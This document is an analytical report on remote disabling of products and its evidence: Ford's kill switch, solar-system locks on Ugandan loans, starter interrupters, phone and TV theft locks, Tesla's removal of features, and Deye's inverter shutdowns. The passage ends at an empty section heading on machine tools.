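### Ford's Start Inhibit and the Bronco claim

Carmakers can now disable a car without an added device. In *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era*, Elvy (2024) warns that starter interrupters and software updates that turn a car's functions on or off both create risks to privacy and security. Ford sells owners a feature called Start Inhibit, which blocks the car from starting, as protection against theft.

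The owner turns on Ford's kill switch in the company's phone app. The vehicle then won't start, even with the right key (Reynolds, 2026, *Ford Offers Kill Switch On Almost All New Models*). If the engine is already running, it keeps running until the driver switches it off. The app also generates a single-use six-digit code, so an owner with no phone signal can release the vehicle from inside it. An owner who loses both the phone and the code can call Ford and prove their identity. The service is free for the first year, then costs $7.99 a month.

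Ford can also help to send the command through its call centre, which works with police officers to trigger the block once an owner has reported a theft and filed a police report, according to Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall*. Some trucks from 2024 and 2025 need only a software update to gain the feature, so an owner's vehicle can gain the ability to be disabled remotely after purchase.

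In a notice to customers of its vehicle-blocking feature for business fleets, Ford said it had found a bug in the function that blocks vehicles on a schedule. It switched off the whole feature while it investigated and released every blocked vehicle. This left the vehicles without that protection against theft, but it avoided stranding customers' drivers. That was a sensible choice because customers buy the feature to protect their own vehicles. A lender with the same bug would have more reason to leave the blocks in place, because a wrongful block harms the borrower rather than the lender.

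In July 2026 a driver named Scott Lubik claimed in a TikTok video that Ford had shut down his new Bronco on an expressway, in traffic moving at about 60 miles an hour, because he was late with a payment. The video received millions of views, but Wright (2026), in *Ford owner says his new car was remotely shut down*, reported that nothing from Ford supported the story. WBAP's *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026) also found no evidence for it.

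Ford's description of Start Inhibit makes the claim unlikely. The feature does not stop a running engine, and Reynolds lists the Bronco Sport, a different model, as eligible, but not the Bronco. Lubik's car could have had some other, undisclosed system, but an ordinary breakdown is a much simpler explanation. New cars sometimes fail, and a driver who knows that a payment is late may connect the two.

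Ford had given people some reason to find the story plausible. In February 2023 the US Patent Office published a Ford patent application that described responding to missed payments by shutting off the radio or air conditioning, locking the driver out or sounding a continuous beep (Smith, 2023, *Ford wants to be able to shut down your air conditioner*). The application also described a self-driving car that would drive itself to a repossession site. Ford told reporters that it had no plans to use the idea, according to Snopes. Ford later dropped both the application and the idea, according to an editor's note in *Ford Gets Patent for Tech That Can Shut Down a Vehicle* (F&I and Showroom, 2023).

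It isn't clear whether Ford has denied the Bronco story itself. WBAP refers to a denial, but Wright reported on the same day, 30 July, that the company had not publicly addressed whether it shut the car down. WBAP may have meant Ford's statements from 2023.

An earlier story, that Tesla had disabled a Cybertruck in August 2025 because its owner, a rapper known as Big Huey, had sung about it, turned out to be a hoax. Tesla denied it, and Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, noted that the truck's screen showed an instruction to return it to a dealer, although Tesla does not sell through dealers. The Bronco video contains no such obvious mistake. A mechanic's report or a record of the commands sent to the car could show what happened, but neither had appeared by the end of July 2026.

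## Does the threat of disabling change behaviour?

Lenders fit locks partly because they expect the threat of disabling to make people pay. A field experiment in Uganda, where a lender could lock borrowers' home solar systems, gives good evidence that it does. The evidence on American starter interrupters is weaker and suggests a much smaller effect. Showing that disabling deters thieves is harder still, even when it makes stolen goods less useful.

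### A solar system as security for school fees

Digital collateral is a financed device that the lender can switch off, instead of repossessing, if the borrower doesn't pay. Ordinary collateral gives the lender something to sell after a default and gives the borrower something to lose. Digital collateral only gives the borrower something to lose, but that can be enough where repossession costs more than the device is worth.

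Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, tested the effect of this threat with Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Its most popular system could power lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers paid for it in small instalments by mobile phone, and if a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment arrived. Customers who had paid off their system could use it as security to borrow cash when school fees were due.

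The loan in the experiment was 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6% of an average household's annual income. Borrowers put down a deposit of 50,000 shillings and, after seven free days, owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. In May 2019, the researchers sent a text message to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, which received no offer, or to one of three offers:

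- The secured group could have the loan if they accepted that Fenix would lock their solar system when they fell behind.
- The unsecured group could have the same loan without the lock.
- The "surprise unsecured" group received the secured offer, but those who accepted it then learned that Fenix would not use the lock after all.

Of the households that the call centre reached, 44% took the secured loan and 51% took the unsecured one. After 200 days, unsecured borrowers had repaid an average of 62% of the loan, and secured borrowers had repaid 11 percentage points more. Of the unsecured borrowers, 47% had repaid in full, and the share was 19 percentage points higher among borrowers with the lock.

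### Who accepts, and what they do afterwards

A lock could raise repayment in two ways. People who expect to miss payments might turn the loan down, leaving the lender with more reliable borrowers. Or the same borrowers might try harder to pay to keep their lights working. The first effect would reduce what economists call adverse selection, and the second would reduce moral hazard.

Members of the surprise group accepted the same stricter offer as the secured group, but after borrowing they faced the same terms as the unsecured group. Any difference in repayment between the surprise and secured groups should therefore come from the lock's effect on behaviour, while a difference between the surprise and unsecured groups should come from who accepted each offer.

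About two-thirds of the gain in repayment came from changed behaviour (roughly 7 points at 200 days) and one-third from selection (roughly 4 points). The split is imprecise, because the selection effect was not statistically significant and Gertler and colleagues could not rule out that the two effects were equal. Some members of the surprise group also heard about the surprise before they had paid the deposit, which makes the comparison less reliable. Among borrowers who paid the deposit first, the total effect was one and a half to two times as large, and behaviour still explained most of it.

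The lock is unlikely to have worked only as a reminder, rather than through fear of losing electricity, because Fenix sent all borrowers the same text messages before and after each due date.

The lock changed behaviour mainly among customers with a poor record on their original solar loan. In this group it raised repayment at 150 days by about 15 points through behaviour and had almost no effect through selection. Among customers with a good record, about 10 points came from selection and 2 from behaviour. The threat evidently did little to change their behaviour because they were going to pay anyway. Selection probably mattered more for them because they valued their electricity more and were less willing to risk it unless they were sure they could pay.

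Fenix also put 169 of the 1,031 loans on the wrong contract at the start, and some borrowers who had been promised a loan without the lock received one with it. The errors lasted 17 days on average. Gertler and colleagues adjusted their repayment estimates for the errors but don't report whether any of these borrowers lost power as a result.

### What the lender gained

The lock reduced the lender's losses but did not make these loans profitable. The monthly return was −3.7% on secured loans and −6.9% on unsecured ones. Multiplying the 3.2-point difference by twelve gives the working paper's annual gain of 38 points, but compounding the monthly losses gives a gap of about 21 points.

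The abstract of the journal version of *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) puts the gain at 49 points and does not explain the change. The working paper also gives 54 points for loans on the right contract throughout. The journal version may therefore have treated the contract errors differently, but that is a guess. The take-up and repayment results stayed the same, according to Oxford University Press's *Do digital technologies offer a better way to loan people money?* (2024).

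The losses arose partly because the researchers, to get enough borrowers, admitted customers whom Fenix would normally have rejected and offered them larger loans than usual. Fenix's ordinary school-fee loans from 2018, which also used the lock, had returned 5.1% a month. So a lender still has to choose its borrowers carefully, even when it can switch off their electricity.

### What the borrowers lost

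Sellers have to carry out the threat only when it fails, so the time a machine spends locked indicates how well the threat works. In Uganda, the median household with a secured loan had its system locked for 50 of the first 200 days. The threat largely failed with the quarter of households whose systems were locked for at least 156 days, while another quarter had theirs locked for no more than about 12 days.

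Some locked days caused no hardship, because a household that didn't need electricity that day could skip the payment and catch up later. Fenix also rarely took a system away. But other households presumably went without electricity because they had no money, and the lender gained nothing from that.

The offer of a loan raised the share of children enrolled in school from 88% to 91% in a typical household with three school-aged children, and the researchers found no significant harm to household finances. These benefits came from the loan, with or without the lock. The argument for the lock is that lenders lose too much on unsecured loans to offer them, so without it most of these families would realistically have had no loan.

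### Why a weaker lock can be better

Gertler and colleagues also built a model in which the strongest lock is not always the best one. They describe a lock's strength by λ, the fraction of a device's value that a household loses when the lender locks it. A household that values the device at v and owes a payment of p will pay, if it has the money, when

λv ≥ p

More households choose to pay when the lock is stronger, so lenders can afford to offer more loans. But a stronger lock also takes more away from households that can't pay because they have lost their income.

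An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 households each value a home solar system at $100. Each system costs the lender $60 to supply, and the lender charges $80, payable later. Twenty of the households will lose their income and be unable to pay.

If the lock removes 70% of the value of a $100 system, a household that refuses to pay saves $80 and loses only $70. Nobody pays, so no lender offers the loan.

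If the lock removes 85%, the 80 households that can pay do so, and each is $20 better off. The other 20 keep $15 worth of use each. The lender collects $6,400 and has spent $6,000. The total benefit is

80 × $20 + 20 × $15 + $400 = $2,300

If the lock removes everything, the same 80 households pay and the lender earns the same $400, but the other 20 get nothing, so the total falls to $2,000. Once the lock is strong enough that every household able to pay does so, making it stronger only hurts the households that can't.

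The researchers' model is more complicated, because households value the device differently and a few more of them repay with each increase in λ. A lender without competitors can also respond to a stronger lock by raising its price, which hurts households that would have received a loan anyway. In one worked example, where households can make a down payment of two-thirds of the device's production cost, household and total welfare both fall once the lock is strong enough. The researchers suggest that a lender could be more lenient by locking the device only after several missed payments.

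The case for leniency is probably stronger for cars. The model assumes that locking the device doesn't affect the household's income, which is reasonable for a few lamps and a radio. A borrower who drives to work may earn less once the lender disables the car, and so become less able to pay.

### Do starter interrupters make people pay?

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with starter interrupters. The largest comparison comes from Subprime Analytics, a Houston consulting firm, and covers about 83,000 loans on cars with either an interrupter or a GPS tracker. F&I and Showroom's *NABD Payment Assurance Study Released* (2009) reports the results. Ken Shilson, the firm's president, presented them at the conference of a trade association of buy-here-pay-here dealers, which he had founded. He said that nobody had paid him for the study and that no device company had supplied data.

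| | No device | Starter interrupter | GPS tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that defaulted | 29.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| Gross loss rate | 34.69% | 39.23% | 31.74% |
| Net loss rate | 25.63% | 24.20% | 20.18% |

The default rate was only 1.4 points lower with an interrupter. Gross losses were higher, though net losses were slightly lower. Shilson's explanation was that the devices led dealers to repossess cars sooner, so they got them back in better condition. If he is right, the devices mostly changed the lenders' behaviour. He also said the devices lowered gross losses over the life of a loan, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures.

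Loans on cars with trackers did better than loans on cars with interrupters on all three measures, although a tracker can't stop a car. Shilson thought customers were less likely to abandon a loan if they knew the dealer could find them. But trackers were newer to the market, so those loans may have had less time to go wrong.

Interrupters were not assigned at random in any of these comparisons. Dealers may have fitted them to the cars of customers they trusted least, which would hide some of the benefit. Better-organised dealers may also have been more likely to buy the devices, which would exaggerate the benefit. It is impossible to tell from the data which effect was larger.

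The effect is also likely to be smaller in America than in Uganda. An American borrower who defaults can expect to lose the car anyway, so an interrupter adds a second, earlier penalty. Fenix physically repossessed the solar system in fewer than 5% of defaults, so its borrowers would have had much less to fear without the lock. A lender might want interrupters even if they had no effect on repayment, since dealers told Shilson that each collector could handle up to twice as many accounts with the devices.

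### Do locks deter phone thieves?

A borrower knows about the lock in advance and can remove it by paying, whereas a thief can't pay to remove it and may not know that it exists. A lock deters theft only if it reduces what the thief expects to earn and the thief knows this before stealing. A lock can make a stolen machine useless to its new owner without meeting either condition.

Phones provide the longest record. An activation lock ties a phone to its owner's account, so someone who steals and erases it can't set it up again without the owner's password. Apple introduced its version in 2013, but London still had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). There might have been more without the locks, but thieves clearly still found phones worth stealing.

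One reason is that a locked phone is still worth money. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, described a trade in stolen phones worth £50 million a year, in which middlemen unlock phones or break them up for parts and gangs smuggle others abroad. That is about £700 for each offence recorded in 2025, which is closer to the price of a working phone than to the price of its parts, though Khan may have been counting the phones' value to their owners. The combines stolen from Melitopol also had valuable parts that no lock could disable.

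Thieves can also get the password from the owner. The Metropolitan Police say early data indicate that, as phone security has improved, criminals increasingly trick victims into revealing their account details by posing as trusted organisations, and sometimes threaten them. A lock that better protects the phone may therefore expose its owner to fraud or intimidation after the theft.

Phone theft in London has recently fallen. There were 71,867 offences in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024, and 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, 19% fewer than in the same period of 2025. The police call this a four-year low, but the 3,963 offences in August 2026 were still about 20% more than in August 2022.

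Apple strengthened its security worldwide in 2026, after more than two years of discussions with the police. That can't explain the fall in 2025, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed afterwards, because the police were also using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition in areas where theft was common. *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (Carey, 2026) reports Apple's change alongside a two-year police campaign that had halved theft in one London hotspot.

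iPhone theft fell by 18% in a year, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). The police gave much of the credit to sharing data with Apple. But theft of all phones fell by about as much over a similar period. If Apple's measures were the main cause, one would expect iPhone theft to have fallen faster than theft of other makes, and these figures give no sign of that. They are a rough test, because the periods differ and iPhones are themselves part of the total.

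Apple and the police share data on whether stolen phones reconnect to a mobile network. This is a better measure of whether a lock makes phones useless than the number of thefts is. If fewer stolen phones reconnected while thefts stayed the same, the lock would be making phones useless without yet deterring thieves.

### Samsung's looted televisions

During unrest in South Africa in July 2021, looters attacked a Samsung distribution centre at Cato Ridge, KwaZulu-Natal. Samsung (2021) described the attack in a statement on 28 July, and then announced that it had blocked the stolen televisions using a function already installed on all its sets.

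Samsung's TV Block takes effect when someone connects a stolen television to the internet. Samsung's server recognises the serial number and disables all of the set's functions (Digital TV News, *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa*, 2021). A set that stays offline doesn't receive the command, so whoever has it could presumably still watch broadcasts through an aerial.

Samsung's remote TV block could hardly have deterred the looters at Cato Ridge if they didn't know about it. SABC News' *Samsung activates remote blocking system on its TVs following looting in KZN* says Samsung activated it on 11 July, but the company's announcement, which Digital TV News dates to August, can be read to mean that the looting began on that date. Either way, the publicity came after the theft. It may have discouraged later looters, but Samsung published no figures on thefts before and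 after, or on how many of the stolen sets it blocked.

Samsung said it wanted to prevent a market in stolen televisions from developing. The block could do this even if the people who stole from the warehouse had never heard of it, because buyers who had read the news might refuse a cheap set without a receipt. That would make future thefts less profitable.

Samsung would restore a television it had blocked by mistake if the customer emailed proof of purchase and a valid television licence. Someone who had unknowingly bought a looted set would probably have had no valid receipt to send. Blocking that set was correct under Samsung's rules, but the buyer bore the loss, and the looter had already been paid.

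## What has Tesla removed from cars after sale?

Tesla has remotely removed driver-assistance functions from used cars and reduced the usable battery capacity of some owners' cars. In the two best-known disputes over used cars, Tesla's records of which features the car should have did not match what the buyer had paid for, and the company reversed the change only after publicity. In 2026 it also removed functions from cars whose owners had fitted unauthorised devices. There is much less evidence that Tesla has disabled an entire car against its owner's wishes, although it reserves the right to do so in its sales contract.

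### A used Model S loses $8,000 of options

Tesla bought back a 2017 Model S from its owner under California's "lemon law", which covers defective cars, because the screen had developed a yellow border. On 15 November 2019 it sold the car at auction to a dealer, United Traders. The window sticker listed Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability (FSD), two driver-assistance packages that together cost $8,000. Most of these details come from Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice*, whose writer saw the car's title and Tesla's invoice. On 18 November, Tesla audited the car remotely and marked both options for removal. A customer whom Jalopnik calls Alec bought the car from the dealer on 20 December.

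The sources disagree about when the options disappeared. Jalopnik first wrote that they went when Alec updated the car's software after buying it, and Electrek, a news site about electric cars, put the update in January. The dealer then told Jalopnik that he had used the functions several times himself, and that they vanished after an update when he had agreed to sell the car but still had it. Alec test-drove it a few days later, and both men assumed the problem was a bug that the next update would fix. According to The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020), Tesla's invoice listed the update as 18 December, two days before Alec bought the car. That fits the dealer's account better than a removal after the sale, although a test drive "a few days later" would then have been very close to the purchase.

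Alec learned the reason in January, when he took the car to Tesla for other repairs. Tesla had written on the invoice that the customer had not purchased the software. Customer support repeated this and offered to sell him the options. Jalopnik published the story in early February 2020, and Tesla restored both options about a week later. Tangermann's *Tesla Returns Autopilot Features to Used Car After Outrage* quotes Alec's account on an owners' forum that a Tesla representative apologised and called the removal an unintentional miscommunication.

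### How a wrong record removes a function

The car kept the hardware for both options. Tesla's server holds a record of which functions each car may use, and an update changes the car's settings to match. This explains how a month could pass between the audit and the removal. Tesla can also remove a function faster. Its 2024 *Full Self-Driving Capability Transfer Agreement*, a form for owners moving FSD to a new car, said that Tesla would remove the function from the old car within 48 hours of delivering the new one. The old car would reboot for a few minutes after the driver parked.

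In Alec's case there were three places to look up what the car had, and they disagreed for over a month:

| Date | Tesla's server record | The car | Sales description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Not known | Options working | Options listed |
| 18 November | Options marked for removal | Options working | Options listed |
| 18 December | Options removed | Options gone | Options listed |
| 20 December | Options removed | Options gone | Options listed |

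Tesla gave its server precedence over the other two. A dealer inspecting the car in late November would have found everything working and could not have seen that Tesla had marked the options for removal. Customer support then made the mistake harder to correct by checking Alec's purchase history, which would not show an option an earlier owner had paid for.

It isn't clear whether anyone had paid Tesla separately for the options. CarAdvice, an Australian car website, reported that the original owner ordered them, in which case the audit was wrong. Electrek suggested that Tesla had added them to raise the car's resale value, as it did with other used cars for a while, and then found no payment for them in the audit. Either way, Tesla had sold the car at auction with the options listed, so it presumably got a higher price because of them.

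Either way, the removal broke Tesla's own rules. Its terms at the time said that only Premium Connectivity, a data service, did not pass to the next owner, according to Engadget's *Tesla accused of abruptly pulling self-driving from a used Model S*. As an experiment, Alec asked a Tesla used-car adviser whether he could save money by having FSD deleted from another car, and the adviser replied that Tesla would not remove it. Car lenders with incorrect payment records have made similar errors.

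### Did Tesla change the record before the auction?

Some Tesla owners have defended the company by arguing that it deleted the options from its records while it still owned the car, as any owner may, and that the change reached the car late. CarAdvice's *Tesla deactivating some features on used cars after owners sell them privately* reports that Tesla Australia may remove functions from a car it has bought back before reselling it.

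The known dates count against this reading. Jalopnik confirmed from the car's title that Tesla sold it on 15 November, and Tesla dated the audit to 18 November. The defence works only if somebody changed the server record before the auction and the audit only found that the car didn't match it. A dated history of changes to the record would settle the matter, but Tesla has not published one.

Even if Tesla had made the change earlier, that would not excuse much, because it auctioned the car with the options still working. Its disclosure statement to the dealer covered needed repairs but did not mention removing anything.

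Nobody has counted how many cars lost functions this way, and only the owners who complained in public are known, so the total could be a handful or a great many. United Traders also told Jalopnik that Tesla had removed the "ludicrous speed package" from a Model X that the dealer had sold to his father-in-law 60 days earlier, again on the ground that he had not paid for it. Engadget noted similar reports on owners' forums, many of which ended with Tesla restoring the function, but none of the Tesla sales staff The Next Web spoke to had heard of Alec's case.

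### Two cuts to batteries

In 2022 Tesla reduced the usable battery capacity of a used Model S to its original factory rating. Tesla built the car in 2013 with a 60 kWh battery and later replaced it under warranty with a 90 kWh one, probably because it had no smaller packs available. It let the owner at the time use the whole battery. The car's third owner took it in for a new computer because the old one relied on 3G mobile networks that were closing. Tesla later phoned him to say it had found and fixed a configuration mistake. The change reduced the car's range by about 80 miles, and Tesla asked for $4,500 to reverse it, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Backtracks On Asking $4.5K To Unlock Model S Range*.

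Jason Hughes, who runs a Tesla parts business, published this account on Twitter on 26 July and said he had confirmed it with logs. autoevolution reports that Tesla restored the full capacity on 27 July and then did the same for another owner with the same problem.

A technician could easily have made this mistake in good faith. Tesla used to sell cars with larger batteries than the buyer had paid for and lock the extra capacity in software, which saved it from making several sizes. Electrek describes a car sold as a Model S 40 that had a 60 kWh battery. Tesla kept using locked packs for some warranty replacements, so a 90 kWh battery in a car built as a 60 might well look like one that somebody had forgotten to lock. But the owner had bought the car as a 90 and showed Tesla proof, so from then on the company was no longer relying on an old record by accident.

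In May 2019, after a Model S caught fire in Hong Kong, Tesla announced that it was changing the charging and temperature settings of Model S and Model X cars to protect their batteries. The update limited the maximum voltage of 1,743 Model S cars in the United States, which reduced their range and slowed their charging. Green Car Reports says the reduction was 10% for about three months and then 7% for another seven. A second update in March 2020 let the voltage recover gradually as people drove.

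One of the owners, David Rasmussen, sued in August 2019. Two years later Tesla agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 million. By then 1,552 cars had regained their full voltage and 57 had received new batteries, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. If those groups don't overlap, 134 cars had yet to be fixed. Each owner was to receive $625, or $1,089,375 in all, plus $410,000 for legal fees and costs, Carscoops reported. The settlement filing described $625 as many times the value of the lost voltage. Norwegian owners got $16,000 each over the same update, according to HotHardware's *Tesla To Pay Paltry $1.5 Million Settlement*.

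In the 2019 update, Tesla limited only the batteries it meant to limit, so the update was not a wrongful disabling in the sense used for Alec's car. The dispute was over whether owners should bear the burden of a precaution. A later lawsuit alleged more broadly that automatic updates had cut the range of Model S and Model X cars by at least 20%, and that some owners would have to pay a third party $500 to $750 to reverse the updates (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2023).

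### The FSD removals of 2026

In April 2026 Tesla began removing Full Self-Driving (FSD) from cars fitted with devices that unlocked it in countries where regulators had not approved it. The devices cost about €500 and plug into the car's CAN bus, the internal network that connects its control units. According to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*, owners in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey said that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, detected the devices and reduced the cars to basic Autopilot. Carscoops reports that Tesla told owners in an in-car message that it had disabled some driver-assistance functions for safety reasons.

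Tesla had a much better case here than against Alec. The owners had altered their cars, and software not approved for local roads can endanger other people. But some Chinese owners who had paid for FSD received notice of a permanent ban, and Teslarati says that Tesla gave no refunds. It also quotes a milder message from Tesla saying that some functions might return after a software update. Tesla may have treated owners differently or changed its mind. In August the accessory seller BASENOR reported that Tesla was lifting some of the bans (*Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks*, 2026), but its only source was one post on X.

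None of these reports describes a car that Tesla penalised by mistake. Such mistakes seem possible, since other accessories connect to the CAN bus, and the owner of a used car might not know that a previous owner had fitted something. A mistake could have consequences beyond the car in South Korea, where unauthorised modifications carry up to two years in prison and police reportedly arrested 80 owners over the devices (Kenney, 2026, *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*).

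Tesla also disabled Autopilot throughout Hong Kong in November 2015 (Addady, 2015, *Tesla Disables Autopilot in Hong Kong*).

### What the current terms allow

Bove (2026) reports that Tesla stopped selling FSD outright on 14 February 2026 and now offers it only as a monthly subscription. A subscription is an authorisation for one function that expires when the driver stops paying. Cars with subscriptions should not lead to disputes like Alec's, because a buyer has no reason to expect the previous owner's subscription to come with the car.

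Purchased copies of FSD historically stayed with the car when its owner sold it privately, which raised the resale price, as Kelley Blue Book explains. Shortly before the February deadline, though, Tesla advertised in an email reproduced by Electrek that a purchased copy would stay with the car "as long as you own it". Tesla also changed the terms of its Luxe Package, a bundle sold with its more expensive models. Under Tesla's *Luxe Package* (2025), FSD passed automatically to the next buyer, while free charging and Premium Connectivity ended with the sale. By February 2026, FSD no longer passed to the next buyer either, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla officially ends outright FSD purchases in Canada and U.S*.

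Owners could also move FSD to a new Tesla under an offer that ended on 31 March 2026. The old car then kept only basic Autopilot. In *Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfers*, Tesla reserves the right to remove the function from the new car if it decides in good faith that the owner broke the terms or misrepresented what the old car had. Tesla's public pages conflict on who qualified, since these transfer terms required an order by 31 March, while *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program* required delivery by then. On the second page, Tesla also promises that transferred FSD will stay with the new car if the owner sells it.

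Whether a used Tesla should come with FSD now depends on when someone bought FSD, whether it was part of a bundle and whether anyone transferred it. A used-car dealer can't tell most of this by looking at the car. Tesla's server has to track it correctly for each car, and the 2019 audit raises doubts about whether it does.

### Has Tesla stopped whole cars?

In August 2025, while denying that it had disabled a rapper's Cybertruck, Tesla wrote that "Tesla does NOT disable vehicles remotely". Yet its *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement* allows Tesla, after any notice the law requires, to "locate and disable the Vehicle electronically" if the buyer defaults, which includes giving false information in the order. Both statements can be true if Tesla never uses this right, but the contract makes it hard to believe that Tesla lacks the ability.

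Mikael Thalen, a journalist and cybersecurity expert, told InsideEVs in *‘I’m In The Middle Of Traffic, Bro’* that nobody had ever shown Tesla shutting down a moving vehicle. He thought the company might be able to limit some functions after a theft. The article also mentions a police department that had successfully disabled a Tesla remotely in a theft case.

In September 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, made the most famous claim. He said he had sent a Cybertruck fitted with a machine gun to fight in Ukraine, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had switched it off remotely, so the truck had to be towed away. Kadyrov offered no evidence, and Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg (2024). There was no confirmation that his trucks had been used on the battlefield, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Chechen leader Kadyrov complains that Musk disconnected his Tesla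 Cybertruck* (2024).

CNN (2024) reported that a day later Kadyrov announced he had sent two more armed Cybertrucks and said the shutdown had not affected them. If Tesla disabled the first truck to keep it out of the war, it had the same reason to disable these two, though it may not have known which trucks they were. An ordinary breakdown would explain why one truck failed and two kept running. Kadyrov also had a reason to blame Musk, who had publicly ridiculed his claim that the first truck was a gift.

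The rapper's story has even less support. The screen was faked, and Malashenko found that the letter the rapper presented as Tesla's legal threat misstated the current job title of the lawyer who had supposedly signed it.

An anonymous Reddit user said that a Tesla he and his father had paid for in full began requiring a password whenever he tried to put it into gear, and that it disappeared from his Tesla app. A tow truck then came for it. Carscoops reports that Tesla had received the father's bank cheque but never cashed it, and that the father had ignored the company's payment emails because he thought they were a scam. Nobody has verified the story, but it is more plausible than Kadyrov's because it describes a specific error in a payment record and an action that Tesla's contract permits. If it is true, Tesla wrongly disabled a whole car.

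A driver may be unable to tell a remotely disabled car from one that has broken down. A remote command should leave an entry on Tesla's server showing when it was sent, to which car and from which account, and a matching entry in the car's log just before the car stopped. A fault is more likely to leave diagnostic codes and a defective part that an independent mechanic can test. If the car works again after Tesla changes a setting, without a repair, a remote change probably caused the problem.

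A faulty software update would complicate this test, because a message from Tesla would have stopped the car by accident. Investigators would then need to know why Tesla made the change as well as when. Tesla stated its reason on Alec's invoice, which said it had removed the options because he hadn't bought them. Kadyrov has published neither a log nor a mechanic's report. The Reddit user could make his case much stronger with the tow yard's paperwork and a photograph of the password screen, but only Tesla's records could show who had locked the car and why.

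## Can a seller stop machines that end up in the wrong country?

Sellers have stopped machines because of their location, most easily when the machines depended on a service the seller provided. SpaceX cut off more than 2,500 Starlink satellite internet terminals in Myanmar and an unknown number in Ukraine by refusing to serve them. Solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, where Deye had not authorised their sale. Japanese toolmakers fit their machines with locks that engage when the machine is moved. Little is known about how many misplaced machines escape these measures.

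### Deye's solar inverters

In mid-November 2024, the solar systems of some American owners of Deye inverters stopped working. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that household appliances use, so a home without a grid connection loses all its power when the inverter stops. According to Public, an opinion newsletter, the screen displayed a message that the inverter was not allowed in "Pakistan/USA/UK" and that the owner should return it to the supplier.

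Deye confirmed part of this to the German technology site heise online (*Photovoltaics*). The company said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a message, but denied having controlled them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message when the check fails.

That denial is narrower than it sounds, because somebody at Deye has to decide which inverters pass the check. The inverters seem to have failed at about the same time, around 15 November. If the check had not changed, each one should have failed soon after its owner installed it, so the timing suggests that Deye had just changed either a list on its server or the inverters' firmware. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German IT blog, concludes that inverters without an internet connection kept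 working, which also suggests that the change came from outside.

Deye can certainly alter its inverters remotely. In a separate German case, it sent out an automatic update that reached even inverters whose owners had blocked a particular address in their firewalls. Some inverters then stopped feeding electricity into the grid, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, apparently because they lacked a safety relay that German rules require.

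The American shutdown followed a dispute over sales territory. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells inverters that Deye makes for it. BornCity reports that Sol-Ark had held exclusive rights to sell them in the United States since 2018 and had gone to court to defend those rights. Other companies still imported Deye-branded inverters as grey-market goods, meaning genuine products sold outside the maker's chosen channels.

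Deye gave heise online a different reason: safety. It said its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States without certification from UL, an American safety standards body. An uncertified inverter may well be a hazard, but UL certification doesn't explain why the message also named Pakistan and the UK. A list of sales territories would explain all three countries. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor in the American market, and its partner Luxpowertek said in a statement that the messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements. Both companies had an interest in embarrassing Deye and Sol-Ark, though, and Deye could have been concerned with both safety and sales territories.

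The owners bore most of the loss, while the importers had already been paid. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, the American installer solarken had heard that many owners did not know they had bought grey-market units. Sol-Ark said that it had no control over Deye's actions and could not service the inverters. It offered the owners its own equivalent models at a reduced price until the end of December, so they could get their power back by buying a second inverter. Deye's *General Warranty Agreement* (2025) does not help these owners either, because it excludes hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery, installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico.

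Deye advised owners to contact it or their vendor for approval. The only detailed account of an inverter being unlocked is a reader's comment under BornCity's post. The reader, a German with a house in Costa Rica, wrote of spending 16 days without power, running water or a working toilet before Deye supplied an unlocking code. The inverter then turned out to have different firmware, and the reader needed Deye's help again.

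Nobody has verified that comment. If it is true, Deye was wrong to say that the problem affected only the United States. Deye may also have disabled the inverter wrongly, since the message did not list Costa Rica, although the inverter was a European version that Deye may not have authorised for use elsewhere. BornCity mentions similar reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. The evidence for shutdowns in Pakistan and the UK is weaker, because it seems to rest on the message naming those countries, and every blocked inverter may display the same text wherever it is.

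It is also unclear how Deye decided which inverters were in the wrong country. One of BornCity's readers guessed that it compared serial numbers with its sales lists. If so, Deye never measured where any inverter was, and someone who legally bought one second-hand and took it abroad could lose or keep power depending on an old sales record.

The US government has since acted against the general risk. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic equipment for sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that foreign firms could turn inverters off remotely. In August the FCC (2026) limited the ban to inverters that work alongside the public grid and can have a remote connection. The Department of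 War had advised that failures of other inverters would have only local effects, though for a household like the one in Costa Rica these can include 16 days without water.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

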